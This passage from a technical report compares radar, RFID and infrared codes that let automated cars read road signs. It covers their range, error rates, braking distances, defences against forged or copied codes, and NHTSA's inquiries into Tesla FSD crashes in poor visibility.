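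This explains why the system suits sign inventories better than navigation. A survey vehicle needs only one read per sign, can drive slowly and can go back for any sign it missed. A car that relies on the tags to steer or brake has one chance to read each of them, at traffic speed. Tags that also carry weather sensors take even longer to read. A reader 65 centimetres away needed between one and four seconds to collect their data.

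Suo and colleagues suggest a faster protocol designed for vehicles. They also suggest building an antenna with a slanted beam into the car door, because an antenna that sticks out at 45 degrees would be bad for aerodynamics and safety.

### How RoS reflects a code to a radar

RoS, the panel that Nolan and colleagues built, is a set of printed circuit boards in a wooden frame, with no chip or battery. Its working area is about 9 centimetres wide and 11 centimetres tall. A radar in the 77–81 GHz band used by cars can read it. The design has to return enough signal to the radar, make that signal stand out from other echoes and put a code in it.

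RoS avoids the mirror effect of a flat metal plate by using Van Atta arrays, which are rows of antennas wired in pairs, the first to the last, the second to the second-last, and so on. If a car's radar is to the left of the panel, its wave reaches the leftmost antenna first and the rightmost last. The wiring swaps these signals, so the rightmost antenna transmits first and the leftmost last. This order sends the wave back to the left, towards the radar. The wires differ in length by whole wavelengths, so they don't disturb the timing. In simulation, the array returned a fairly even signal over about 120 degrees, while an ordinary row of metal patches returned a strong one only when the radar faced it directly.

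The radar still has to distinguish the panel's echo from those of lamp posts, trees and other signs. Nolan and colleagues did this using polarisation, the direction in which a radio wave's electric field oscillates. Most roadside objects barely change it. The researchers turned half of the panel's antennas by 90 degrees, so that a wave arriving with vertical polarisation leaves with horizontal polarisation. They also turned one of the radar's antennas so that it picks up mainly waves with this changed polarisation.

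This arrangement typically weakened the echoes of ordinary objects to between a fortieth and an eightieth of their usual strength, but weakened the panel's echo only to about a twentieth. This made the panel's echo two to four times stronger relative to those of its surroundings. The software also checked the size of each object, since the panel appears smaller on radar than most roadside objects. In tests with a parking meter, a street lamp, road signs, pedestrians and trees less than half a metre from the panel, the software identified the panel every time and raised no false alarms.

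The code depends on the spacing of vertical columns of arrays. One column is always present as a reference, and there are four more positions, each of which holds a column for a 1 or stays empty for a 0. Each column reflects part of the radar signal, and these echoes strengthen or cancel each other depending on how far each has travelled. For two columns a distance d apart, the strength of the combined echo is proportional to

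1 + cos(4πdu / λ),

where λ is the wavelength, about 3.8 millimetres, and u is the cosine of the angle between the row of columns and the direction of the radar. As the car drives past, u changes and the echo rises and falls in a ripple.

The four positions are 6, 7.5, 9 and 10.5 wavelengths from the reference column. As the car's view of the panel swings from 30 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other, u changes by 1, and the four columns produce 12, 15, 18 and 21 ripples. The software separates these ripples with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. A peak at 15 ripples, for example, means the column at 7.5 wavelengths is present. Pairs of coding columns also create ripples, but Nolan and colleagues chose the positions so that their frequencies fall outside the range used for the code.

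In road tests at 10 to 30 mph, the signal stayed clear enough to decode, and artificial fog made little difference. The test radar had a range of at most 6 metres. Nolan and colleagues calculate that a commercial radar, with more power and less noise, could reach 52 metres, but they have not tested this. The radar cannot read a panel that another vehicle completely blocks, so they suggest mounting panels higher than the traffic and installing spares along the road.

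### How often a car could misread the code

Nolan and colleagues estimated the bit error rate with a standard formula, based on how clearly the peaks for 1s stood out from the readings for 0s. Counting wrong bits directly would have taken millions of drives. The estimated rate was below 0.6% in typical conditions. The formula assumes a simple pattern of random noise, so it may understate errors from unusual events, such as a lorry passing close to the panel.

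If errors in the four bits are independent and nothing corrects them, an error rate of 0.6% per bit gives a 97.6% chance (0.994⁴) of reading the whole code correctly. The car could therefore misread up to about 2.4% of the panels it passes. Four bits allow only 16 codes, and if a road authority used all of them, every misreading would look like a valid message.

The most dangerous mistakes would be rarer if the codes involved differed by at least two bits. If "stop" is 1111 and "45 limit" is 1110, an error in the last bit makes a limit sign read as a stop sign. That would happen on about 0.6% of passes, six times the rate of false codes assumed in the earlier stop-sign example. If "45 limit" is 1100 instead, the last two bits both have to be wrong, which would happen about once in 28,000 passes if the errors are independent.

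The authority could also use one of the four bits as a check, set so that the number of 1s is always even. This would leave only eight messages, but the car could detect any single wrong bit and discard the reading. The rate of undetected misreadings would fall from 2.4% to about 0.02%. The car would still lose the information in the discarded readings, but it would detect that it had failed to read the sign.

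A larger panel could carry more bits, including some for error correction. However, a six-bit panel would be about 13 centimetres wide, and at that width the method works properly only from 9 metres or more away, which is beyond the prototype's range.

### Tags that switch their reflection on and off

RoS works only if the car moves past it, but a tag with a small electronic switch can send a code to a stationary radar. In R-fiducial, Bansal and colleagues put switches in the wires of a Van Atta array. The tag reflects the signal back to the radar when the switches are on, and reflects much less when they are off. A small processor operates the switches in a fixed 31-bit pattern that is different for each tag. The radar's software compares the incoming signal with every known pattern and selects those that match. Bansal and colleagues count 31 patterns that are different enough to tell apart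 reliably, so a tag can carry one of 31 messages, about twice as many as RoS.

The radar can identify the tag from a single pulse, which takes 0.6 milliseconds including the pause after it. Combining 64 pulses takes 38 milliseconds and extends the range from about 6 metres to more than 25. The radar detected the tag in all 100 measurements at each distance up to 25 metres, though 100 successes in a row are still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 3%. Tags that are close together are harder to tell apart. In the most difficult arrangement of three tags, the detector scored 0.627 after 2.4 milliseconds and 0.999 after 38 milliseconds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

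Bansal and colleagues also detected a tagged stop sign in fog from 10 metres away, and report that detection stayed reliable with the radar on a moving car. They used an ordinary 24 GHz radar with unmodified hardware, which is an advantage over RoS because, as they point out, most car radars have antennas for only one polarisation. They have not tested the tag in the 77 GHz band because they could not get the components.

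Soltanaghaei, Prabhakara and colleagues (2021), in *Millimetro*, describe a simpler switched tag with a range of over 100 metres. Each tag switches at a steady rate of a few hundred times a second, and the radar identifies it by that rate. The slow switching uses only 2.4 microwatts, and they calculate that a coin cell could power the tag for more than 25 years. R-fiducial uses about 145 microwatts, and its coin cell should last one to two years.

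A passing car's movement shifts the frequency of its echo, and this shift may be mistaken for a tag's switching. To avoid this, Soltanaghaei and colleagues choose switching rates away from the frequencies that moving cars produce, and they look for several related frequencies instead of one. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their simulations, a car moving near the tag made Millimetro's method less reliable than their own. When they ran both methods on their own tag, detection with Millimetro's method began to fall beyond 10 metres. They also say that the 100-metre tests used a larger tag than the one in the power estimate, with antennas that cover only 12 degrees. Such a tag would work best on a long, straight approach. An independent test would be more convincing, because Bansal and colleagues are comparing a rival's system with their own.

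A printed reflector is much less developed. Junker, Ge and colleagues (2022) describe one in a conference poster, *FlexVAA*. They printed a Van Atta array in conductive ink on flexible plastic, so that road crews could stick it on existing signs without covering them. The array needs no power. One sticker increased the power reflected from a surface by about 12%, and a stack of three by about 34%. The stickers do not carry a code yet.

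| Prototype | Power on the sign | Longest range | What it can carry | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoS | none | 6 m | 4 bits | car at 10–30 mph; artificial fog |
| R-fiducial | 145 µW | over 25 m | one of 31 codes | moving car; stop sign in fog at 10 m |
| Millimetro | 2.4 µW | over 100 m | one of several dozen switching rates | indoors and outdoors |
| FlexVAA | none | not reported | no code yet | laboratory |

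RoS has the most convincing combination of road and fog tests, but the shortest measured range of the three prototypes that carry a code. R-fiducial seems the most practical for a stop sign in town, if road authorities are willing to replace its batteries or add small solar cells.

### Whether the car has time to stop

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 14 metres to stop (13.9² / (2 × 7)). If the car reads a stop sign's code from 6 metres away, it has 0.43 seconds before it reaches the sign. Even if it brakes immediately, it will pass the sign at about 38 km/h. If it reads the code from 25 metres away, it has 1.8 seconds and can stop.

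| | 50 km/h | 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to travel 6 m | 0.43 s | 0.24 s |
| Time to travel 25 m | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Distance to stop at 7 m/s² | 14 m | 45 m |
| The same, with a half-second delay before braking | 21 m | 57 m |
| Distance to stop at 3 m/s², with the same delay | 39 m | 117 m |

At 90 km/h, even 25 metres is far too short, because a car that started braking at that distance would still be doing about 60 km/h at the sign. The last row of the table may be the most relevant, since radio codes are most useful in rain, fog and snow, when the road is often slippery. Gentle braking also makes a rear-end collision less likely. Bansal and colleagues cite a stopping distance of at least 25 metres from 30 mph once the driver has been alerted, which would cover the whole range at which their radar detected every tag.

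The time available with RoS is shorter than its 6-metre range suggests, because the car has to pass through a range of viewing angles before it can decode the panel. A stronger radar would not solve this. If the panel faces oncoming traffic and stands three metres to the side of the car's path, a car starting 52 metres away would have to come within about 7 metres before its viewing angle had changed by 20 degrees, the narrowest range that Nolan and colleagues tried. A stronger radar would mainly help the car read panels across several lanes.

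RFID has a similar problem. Its range in the 2019 Vermont trial was 30 feet (about 9 metres), which is less than the distance a car travelling at 50 km/h needs to stop.

One solution is to put the code ahead of the sign, as Nolan and colleagues suggest for RoS. If the car finishes reading the panel as it passes, the panel has to stand at least 57 metres before the stop line on a 90 km/h road, or 117 metres to allow for gentle braking. A tag readable from 25 metres away could stand 25 metres closer to the line in either case. Speed limit signs need less advance distance, since the new limit usually doesn't apply until the driver has passed the sign.

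If the code is moved away from the sign, "stop" would also have to become "stop in 60 metres", or the car would need a map to work out which junction the code refers to. A car that turns onto a side road between the panel and the junction would have to discard the message. However, a lorry that knocked down the stop sign would probably leave the panel standing, so the sign and the code would have one fewer shared cause of failure.

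### Codes that a camera reads

Optical codes can have a much longer range. In *"Invisible" 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs*, Snyder, Dunn and colleagues describe a system from the materials company 3M. A layer over the sign is almost transparent to people but shows a square barcode in near-infrared light, which is just beyond what the eye can see. To read the code, the car needs an infrared lamp and a camera with a matching filter.

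In 2017, Snyder and colleagues put up 15 signs with these codes in roadworks on a motorway near Detroit and drove past at 35 to 90 km/h. The first version was read from an average of 36 metres by day and 37 metres at night. Better materials and software raised this to 95 metres by day and 86 metres at night. At 90 km/h, 95 metres gives the car 3.8 seconds, enough for a hard stop but not a gentle one. Snyder and colleagues say motorway speeds require about 150 metres. Their averages cover only successful readings, so they do not show how many signs the camera missed.

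The barcode also carries far more data than RoS. The version in these tests was 56 centimetres wide and held 12 blocks of eight bits. Six blocks carried the message, enough for 281 trillion different codes, and the other six let the software repair up to three damaged blocks. The message can include the type of sign, its exact position and its installation date. According to Snyder and colleagues, the United States has more than five hundred federal sign designs, so numbering them all would take at least nine bits, compared with the four that RoS has.

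However, if one camera reads both the barcode and the picture, a dirty lens makes both unreadable, as with the infrared code that Sayin and colleagues designed. A separate infrared camera would keep working if the ordinary one failed, but thick fog or snow on the sign could still block both. The barcode mainly protects against errors in recognition software. If a pattern that is transparent to infrared makes the software read "stop" as "45 limit", the car can still get the right answer from the barcode, but an opaque sticker over enough of the sign would damage the barcode too.

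### A roadside sensor that reports to the car

EyeDAR, a roadside radar sensor that Rice University announced in 2026, reports what is on the road at that moment, whereas these signs give the car information fixed in advance. It is about the size of an orange and could fit on a traffic light or streetlight. EyeDAR picks up some of the radar signal that scatters away from the car. A 3D-printed lens focuses the signal onto one of a set of antennas behind it, and the position of that antenna shows the direction the signal came from. The sensor then sends the result back to the car as 0s and 1s by switching between absorbing and reflecting the car's radar waves.

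EyeDAR could therefore report pedestrians, which coded signs cannot do. According to Rice University, EyeDAR finds directions more than 200 times faster than conventional radar designs. The evidence is still preliminary because the researchers have been testing a prototype in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections, and a busy junction would have many more reflecting surfaces.

EyeDAR also depends on the car's radar to detect objects and to send its report. If that radar fails, the car loses both its own radar readings and EyeDAR's.

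### Combining the camera with the code

The tests above measure how well a car can read a code, but no car in them combined the code with its camera's reading of the same sign. Suo and colleagues used a camera only to check the RFID lane positions, and Nolan and colleagues used one to record where the radar was. No test involved someone trying to deceive the camera or the code. The results therefore support the claim that a radio code can get through when visibility is poor, but they do not show how much safer a car would be with both sources.

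Earlier papers also combined vision with radio. *Robust Traffic Signs Detection by Means of Vision and V2I Communications* (2011) used vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) communication. Suo and colleagues group it with radio systems that need a continuous power supply at the sign, a drawback that passive tags avoid. They also cite a 2016 paper on using RFID and vision together to find a car's lane.

A useful trial would have to count joint errors, where the camera misreads a sign and the car also misreads its code, as in the earlier example of a camera and a radar in heavy rain. If the camera misreads 1% of signs and the car misreads 2.4% of codes, we would expect two or three joint errors in 10,000 passes if the errors were independent. Twenty would suggest a common cause, perhaps overgrown hedges or awkwardly angled signs. The trial would also need to include altered signs, missing tags and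 tags with the wrong code, because undamaged signs with working tags would produce very few disagreements for the software to resolve.

It would also have to record when each reading arrives. Suppose the camera misreads a stop sign as "45 limit" from 60 metres away, and the car receives the "stop" code at 25 metres. For the first 35 metres, or 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h, the software has only the camera's misreading. If the car slows down while it waits for a code, the correction may still come in time, but the car can wait for a code only if a map or an earlier message indicates that the sign has a tag. If it continues at full speed and receives the code only as it passes the sign, the correction comes too late.

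## Forged, copied and outdated codes

Reading a "stop" code establishes that something within range sent or reflected it, but not who put it there, whether it belongs at this junction or whether it still applies. Five things can go wrong, and no single check catches them all.

| Problem | Example | Checks that help |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | Somebody makes a "stop" tag for a road with no stop sign | Digital signature |
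| Copied code | Somebody duplicates a real stop sign's tag and puts the copy on a motorway | Signed location and direction; a fresh challenge |
| Relayed code | Radio equipment passes on live replies from a real tag in another street | Signed location; timing the reply |
| Blocked or removed code | Somebody takes the tag off its post | A map of where tags should be |
| Outdated code | A crew removes the sign but leaves its tag | Expiry date; a list of withdrawn codes |

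### What a digital signature adds

A code is easy to fake when a sign has no security. A car that recognises RoS or R-fiducial codes would also accept a home-made copy. *Fully Integrated Passive UHF RFID Tag for Hash-Based Mutual Authentication Protocol* points out that an ordinary RFID tag can be forged because it sends the same identity number to every reader.

A digital signature prevents invented codes. *Trust but Verify* (2021) describes the three operations involved, which would work like this for a road sign:

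1. The road authority generates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to every car.
2. It runs a signing program on the message, such as "stop", using the private key. The result is a long number, the signature, which the tag stores with the message.
3. The car runs a checking program on the message, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if all three match.

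If somebody changes "45 limit" to "stop", the signature check fails. Producing a valid signature for the new message without the private key would take an impractical amount of computing.

Digital signatures suit road signs well because the sender signs once and every receiver can check the result without contacting the sender, as *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) notes for broadcasts in general. The car also needs to know that the public key belongs to the road authority. It can rely on a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a higher authority, that a key belongs to a particular organisation or device. The carmaker can build the higher authority's public key into the car so that the car can check the certificate.

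The main obstacle to signing the codes is their limited capacity. A signature of the type common in vehicle messages takes 512 bits, while RoS holds 4 bits and the 3M barcode holds 96. Some RFID tags have enough memory, but reading more data takes longer.

### Why a signed code can still be copied

A signature does not prevent copying, because a copy is identical to the original. If somebody copies a signed "stop" message onto a tag beside a motorway, the car's signature check succeeds, since the road authority did sign that message, although for a different place.

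The authority can limit the use of copied codes by signing a location and direction along with the word "stop", as in "stop, northbound traffic, at these coordinates". The car then compares these with its own position and heading. If it knows its position to within five metres, it will reject a copy on another road 400 metres away. A copy on the same approach would still be accepted, but it would do little harm because the car has to stop anyway.

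The message should identify the road as well as the location and direction, because a slip road may run a few metres from a motorway in the same direction. Like a stored map, the check depends on satellite positioning, so an attacker who gives the car a false position can make a copied code appear to be in the right place.

### Tags that answer a fresh challenge

A tag with a secret key can prove that it is not a copy. The reader sends a random number, called a challenge, and the tag returns it encrypted with its key. The next challenge will be different, so a recording of the old answer is useless. FEIG's *New Tolling Security and Speed Requirements with UCODE DNA*, a page from a company that sells RFID readers, contrasts such chips with tags that rely on fixed numbers, passwords or stored signatures.

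Road toll tags need protection against copying. In a conference keynote, Martinez (2017) described copying a real tag's data into an emulator and using the emulator to pay tolls. Standards from 2013 onwards added authentication commands, and in March 2026 ISO published the third edition of its standard for tags that use AES-128, a widely used encryption method with a 128-bit key (ISO, 2026).

A passive tag must do this calculation with the little power it gets from the reader, and the ordinary protocol gives it very little time to reply. *Modern Symmetric Cryptography methodologies and its applications* (2009) describes a solution in which the reader sends the challenge and collects the answer later. The reader can challenge other tags while the first one calculates. Martinez put the time saved this way at 25% for two tags and 50% for three.

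The calculation can be short. *Wisecr* (2021) reports that a batteryless radio-powered device with AES hardware encrypts one 128-bit block in 167 clock cycles, or 0.17 milliseconds at one million cycles per second. Sending the messages probably takes longer. *KIMAP* (2012), a proposed authentication protocol, calculates 1.52 milliseconds for the reader's transmissions and 0.20 milliseconds for the tag's. It assumes 5 to 10 milliseconds for a complete authentication, based on a requirement that a reader handle at least 200 tags per second rather than on a measurement.

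Even an authentication attempt lasting 10 milliseconds would be fast enough for a passing car. With the sideways antenna described earlier, which covers 3.5 metres of road, a car at 90 km/h has the tag in range for 140 milliseconds, enough for 14 attempts. If each attempt had only a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 96% of passes. The car travels 25 centimetres during each attempt, a tiny fraction of its stopping distance. Authentication therefore adds little delay, but a chip that needs more power has to be closer to the reader, and range was already the main problem.

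Toll systems have authenticated tags at much higher speeds. RFID Journal's *RFID Breaks Speed Records for Tolling Solution* describes passive vehicle tags with AES keys that readers could initially read at 130 km/h, and the RAIN Alliance, an industry group, later reported 220 km/h. These are suppliers' results, and toll systems reverse the arrangement used for road signs by putting the tag on the car and the reader above the road, fixed in a position that suits it.

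This reversal also makes the keys harder to protect. With AES, the tag and the device that checks its answer need the same secret key. A toll company can keep its keys in its own readers and servers, but with road signs, every car would need the keys for every tag it might pass. Somebody who extracted them from one car could forge any of those tags. The car could instead send the answer to a server for checking, but it would need a connection, and the server would learn where the car was. A tag with its own private key would avoid the shared secret, but it would have to do a more demanding calculation.

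A challenge also does not reveal that somebody has moved a genuine tag to another post. Traffic Technology Today describes toll tags that destroy themselves when removed from the windscreen, and signpost tags could do the same.

### Relayed, missing and outdated codes

In a relay attack, equipment near the car forwards the challenge to a genuine tag elsewhere and returns the tag's answer. The answer is correctly encrypted, so it passes the check. If the encrypted answer also includes the tag's location, the car can reject a reply from a distant street, just as it rejects a copy.

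Another defence is to time the reply. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so relaying to a tag 300 metres away adds at least two microseconds to the round trip. A car could not detect this delay if the tag's calculation took milliseconds and varied by more than two microseconds. A timing check would therefore need a separate, very fast exchange with almost no calculation.

Cryptography cannot help with a missing code, because there is no message to check. A map can show that a tag should be present, but not whether it is broken, stolen or covered in snow.

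Outdated codes are also difficult to handle because a code's signature stays valid after the sign has gone. An expiry date limits how long an outdated code can mislead cars, but crews must then rewrite the tags regularly. If a road authority has 10,000 tags and each is valid for a year, crews must rewrite about 27 a day. With ten-year tags they would rewrite about three a day, but a forgotten tag could mislead cars for up to ten years. The authority could instead send cars a signed list of withdrawn tags. However, a car that can receive this list could also receive an updated map of the signs, which would make the tags less useful.

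### Error correction and the game with an attacker

*Reliable Smart Road Signs* tries to detect when somebody has altered a code. Sayin and colleagues divide their infrared pattern into symbols of several bits each and use Reed-Solomon codes, the type of error correction found in QR codes. If every two valid patterns differ in at least d symbols, the car can repair up to (d − 1)/2 damaged symbols, rounded down. For example, a code with d = 13 can repair six.

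The table shows four of their codes when weather or dirt damages each symbol with a probability of 10% and nobody has attacked the sign.

| Size of pattern | Possible signs | Symbols the car can repair | Misread or unreadable | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 bits | 32,768 | 1 of 7 | 15.0% | 48.2% |
| 21 bits | 512 | 2 of 7 | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| 44 bits | 4,096 | 4 of 11 | 0.28% | 1.5% |
| 60 bits | 4,096 | 6 of 15 | 0.03% | 0.18% |

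The larger patterns with few message symbols are very reliable against random damage, but an attacker can change as many symbols as they like, and nobody would notice because people can't see the infrared pattern. Sayin and colleagues therefore add a rule that raises an alert based on how many symbols the car had to repair. If the car can't decode the pattern at all, an investigation always follows.

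The rule comes from modelling a game between a designer and an attacker. The designer moves first and sets the probability of an alert for each number of repaired symbols. The attacker, who knows the rule, then chooses which sign to alter and how. The designer's loss rises with undetected attacks, wrong or unreadable signs, and false alarms, and falls with the number of symbols the attacker has to change. The best rule minimizes this loss against the worst attacker. An ordinary computer can find it in advance, even for about a million possible signs.

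For the 60-bit code with 1% random damage, the rule lowered the calculated upper limit on the cost from 1,280 to 100. Sayin and colleagues simplified the calculation by giving the attacker more power than is physically possible. With their chosen weights, the true cost without any alerts could never exceed 200, because undetected attacks and wrong readings each add at most 100. The reduction therefore gives little information about how often a real attacker would succeed.

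The results also come entirely from simulations that damage each symbol independently at random. Mud or a branch would usually cover several neighbouring symbols at once, so badly damaged patterns are more common than the table suggests.

The model's most serious security limit is that it has no keys or signatures. Error correction protects a code from damage and clumsy alteration, but not from a clean forgery. If an attacker replaces the whole "stop" pattern with a perfect "45 limit" pattern, the car finds no damaged symbols to repair, and the alert rule would be unlikely to catch the change because it generally reacts to high error counts. Sayin and colleagues suggest combining their codes with ordinary sign recognition in future work, which would at least reveal a mismatch between the picture and the code.

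### Signed messages from roadside transmitters

A roadside transmitter with its own power supply and clock can sign many new messages a second. In vehicle-to-infrastructure systems, these messages can cover traffic lights, roadworks and speed limits. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), the North American security system stops devices without valid certificates from sending messages that pass the signature check. Receivers can also detect recordings of old messages by their timestamps and expired certificates.

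| | Fixed reflective code | RFID tag with a secret key | Signed roadside message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | no protection | protected while the keys stay secret | protected while the keys stay secret |
| Copied code | no protection | protected unless somebody moves the tag | time and location limit reuse |
| Relayed code | no protection | needs a location or timing check | time and location limit reuse |
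| Blocked code | needs a map | needs a map | needs a map or earlier messages |
| Outdated code | crew must visit | crew must visit | operator can update it remotely |
| Power at the sign | none or a small battery | none | continuous |

Signed messages give the best protection overall, but they need a continuous power supply, which makes them expensive to install at every stop sign. Like signed tags, they also can't guarantee that a message is true, because a signature only verifies who sent it. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* gives the example of a vehicle with valid certificates but tampered sensors, which can broadcast a false position that passes every check. A road crew can cause the same problem by accident if it enters the wrong speed limit and the transmitter signs it.

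Signing and checking also take time. Chen (2026), in *Comparison of Credential Management Systems Based on the Standards of IEEE, ETSI*, timed the American, European and Chinese systems on the same type of in-car unit. Checking took longest with the American system because its compact certificates do not contain the sender's full public key, so the car has to reconstruct it. Signing took longest with the Chinese system because its algorithm includes an extra step.

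### Managing certificates, withdrawing them and protecting privacy

Someone has to issue certificates, withdraw them when a key leaks and decide which issuers to trust. Vehicle systems use two types of certificate. Chen explains that each device first gets a long-term enrolment certificate, which serves as its official identity. The device uses this to request authorisation certificates, with which it signs its everyday messages.

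Having two types protects privacy. A car that signed everything with one certificate would be easy to track, so cars use short-lived certificates without names and change them regularly. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that frequent changes strain storage and distribution, while infrequent ones make it easier to link a car's messages. Road signs don't have this problem because their locations are public. A car that only checks a signature stored in a tag doesn't have to identify itself either.

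Withdrawing a certificate is harder than issuing one. The usual method is a revocation list of certificates that devices should no longer trust, and ISO/TC 204's *US SCMS Manager Policy* includes one. According to the 2025 study of identity management, the frequent, data-heavy updates to such lists are impractical for fast-moving vehicles. A car that has been offline for a week may still accept a roadside transmitter whose key was stolen during that week. Short-lived certificates shorten the time a stolen key remains useful, but the transmitter has to keep fetching new ones.

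The ITS Joint Program Office's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, a U.S. government factsheet, reports that several commercial providers already supply certificates for real deployments. But 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), an industry association report, found no commonly accepted certificate policy in the United States or Canada. If a car and a transmitter use different providers whose top-level authorities don't trust each other, the car can't trust the transmitter's messages. Chen finds that the certificate formats of the three regions are now fully compatible, but a car that can read a foreign certificate may still be unable to trust it.

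The 5GAA report proposes a shared list of trusted authorities that at least three of five appointed "electors" would have to sign, so one stolen elector key would not be enough to add a false authority. Under the proposed policy, nobody should use the certificates where doing so could lead directly to death or injury. The policy's examples are nuclear plants, aircraft navigation and weapons, so this may be standard legal wording, but it could arguably cover a car that brakes or drives on because of a signed message.

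The European Union has a common policy and a central trust list, though in July 2026 the European Commission still described the list's public website as a pilot. Carmakers can also run their own authorities. For example, TÜV NORD's *Trust Service Providers for Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS)* lists a certification for Volkswagen's top-level authority that ran until 27 February 2026.

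### Attacks on road messages

People have already tampered with road messages meant for human drivers. *Intelligent Transportation System Security*, an article on hacked electronic message signs, reports that the first physical break-in happened more than a decade earlier and that attackers can also gain access remotely. It attributes part of the problem to road agencies that regard such attacks as unlikely and minor.

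No one broke a signature in these incidents, so they are weak evidence of how well signed vehicle messages would resist attack. They do show that the equipment that produces a message can be the easier target. An attacker who takes over a sign's controller can send false messages with valid signatures if the controller signs whatever the operator enters.

### Whether an open code adds security

A code that anyone can write protects a car mainly against accidental failures, such as faded paint or an ordinary camera error. It may even make a deliberate attack easier. Altered signs rarely fooled the commercial cars described earlier, but a copied reflective code should work on any car that can read such codes and relies on them. The attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the car's recognition software.

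An open code can still make one attack harder. An attacker who wants a car to drive through a junction without stopping must both deceive the camera and remove or replace the "stop" code, if the car treats that code as a reason to stop and never treats another code as permission to ignore a stop sign. However, anybody with a forged "stop" code can make the car brake.

Authentication with a location check removes most of that risk, because an attacker can no longer easily write a "stop" code for a motorway. An attacker can still remove a code, but a missing code is less dangerous than a false one if the car has a map showing where to expect codes and can slow down when it doesn't receive one.

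## What cars on public roads have shown

In the tests and attack experiments, researchers chose which fault to introduce. Records from public roads show which faults occur in everyday driving, but they rarely show how a different set of sensors would have performed. Most of the evidence concerns Tesla, which removed radar from its cars and relies on cameras, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with cameras, LiDAR and radar.

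### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it. In October 2024 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into four FSD crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the last step before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in November 2023.

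FSD has a degradation detection system, which should recognise when the camera view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

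A likely reason is that the software judges how well the cameras can see from the cameras' own images. Fog that hides a stopped lorry can produce an image much like that of a pale, empty road. NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe how the detection software works, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the same conditions can cause both the cameras and the software that monitors them to fail. A radar echo from 60 metres ahead, where the camera image shows nothing, would give the software a separate reason to doubt the image.

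A late warning helps a driver little more than no warning. At 90 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to look up and react travels 50 metres before starting to brake. Hard braking takes another 45 metres, as calculated earlier, so the driver needs almost four seconds' warning to stop before a stationary obstacle. Tesla also made the warning less noticeable in 2024 by changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime, and NHTSA has asked why.

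Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. At the time of the March upgrade, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that its "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Better processing might help with glare, but it cannot recover light that fog scattered before it reached the lens.

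The nine crashes are good evidence that the self-check can fail in ordinary bad conditions. They don't show how often it fails, because NHTSA has not published how many miles people drive with FSD in fog or glare. The count may be too low, because Tesla described gaps in how it labels its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents. The crashes don't show that radar would have prevented them, since there is no comparable record of Teslas with radar in the same conditions. An attentive driver might have prevented some of them.

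Tesla's public claims make the finding more serious, because they affect how closely drivers watch the road. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), lists a post in which chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a video about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asked whether this and 14 other examples match what the system can do.

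### The file titled "Radar Saves Us"

In the same letter, dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had provided during the first stage of the inquiry. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The agency requested internal communications about why Tesla staff wrote the document and how they reviewed it, the supporting technical reports, the test records and original data, and an explanation of how the document related to any design changes.

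Tesla's answers were due on August 12. On August 5, it asked for six more weeks to locate and compile material for eight of the letter's 24 requests, including this one. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline to September 23, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's answer does not appear to be public, and in October Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the inquiry as still under way.

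The document's contents are not public either. According to Playtech.ro's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so it does not prove that Tesla thought removing radar was a mistake. The test records could be much more informative, particularly if they compare the same situations with and without radar.

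Outsiders may never be able to check them. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the inquiry were either fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction. Companies often have legitimate reasons to protect technical data, but redaction also prevents the public from evaluating the evidence.

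### Braking for nothing

NHTSA has also investigated the opposite error, in which a Tesla slows sharply for an obstacle that isn't there, known to drivers as phantom braking. The agency opened its inquiry in February 2022 and announced its closure on July 2, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the inquiry covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 and about 25,900 unique reports. The agency identified no collisions.

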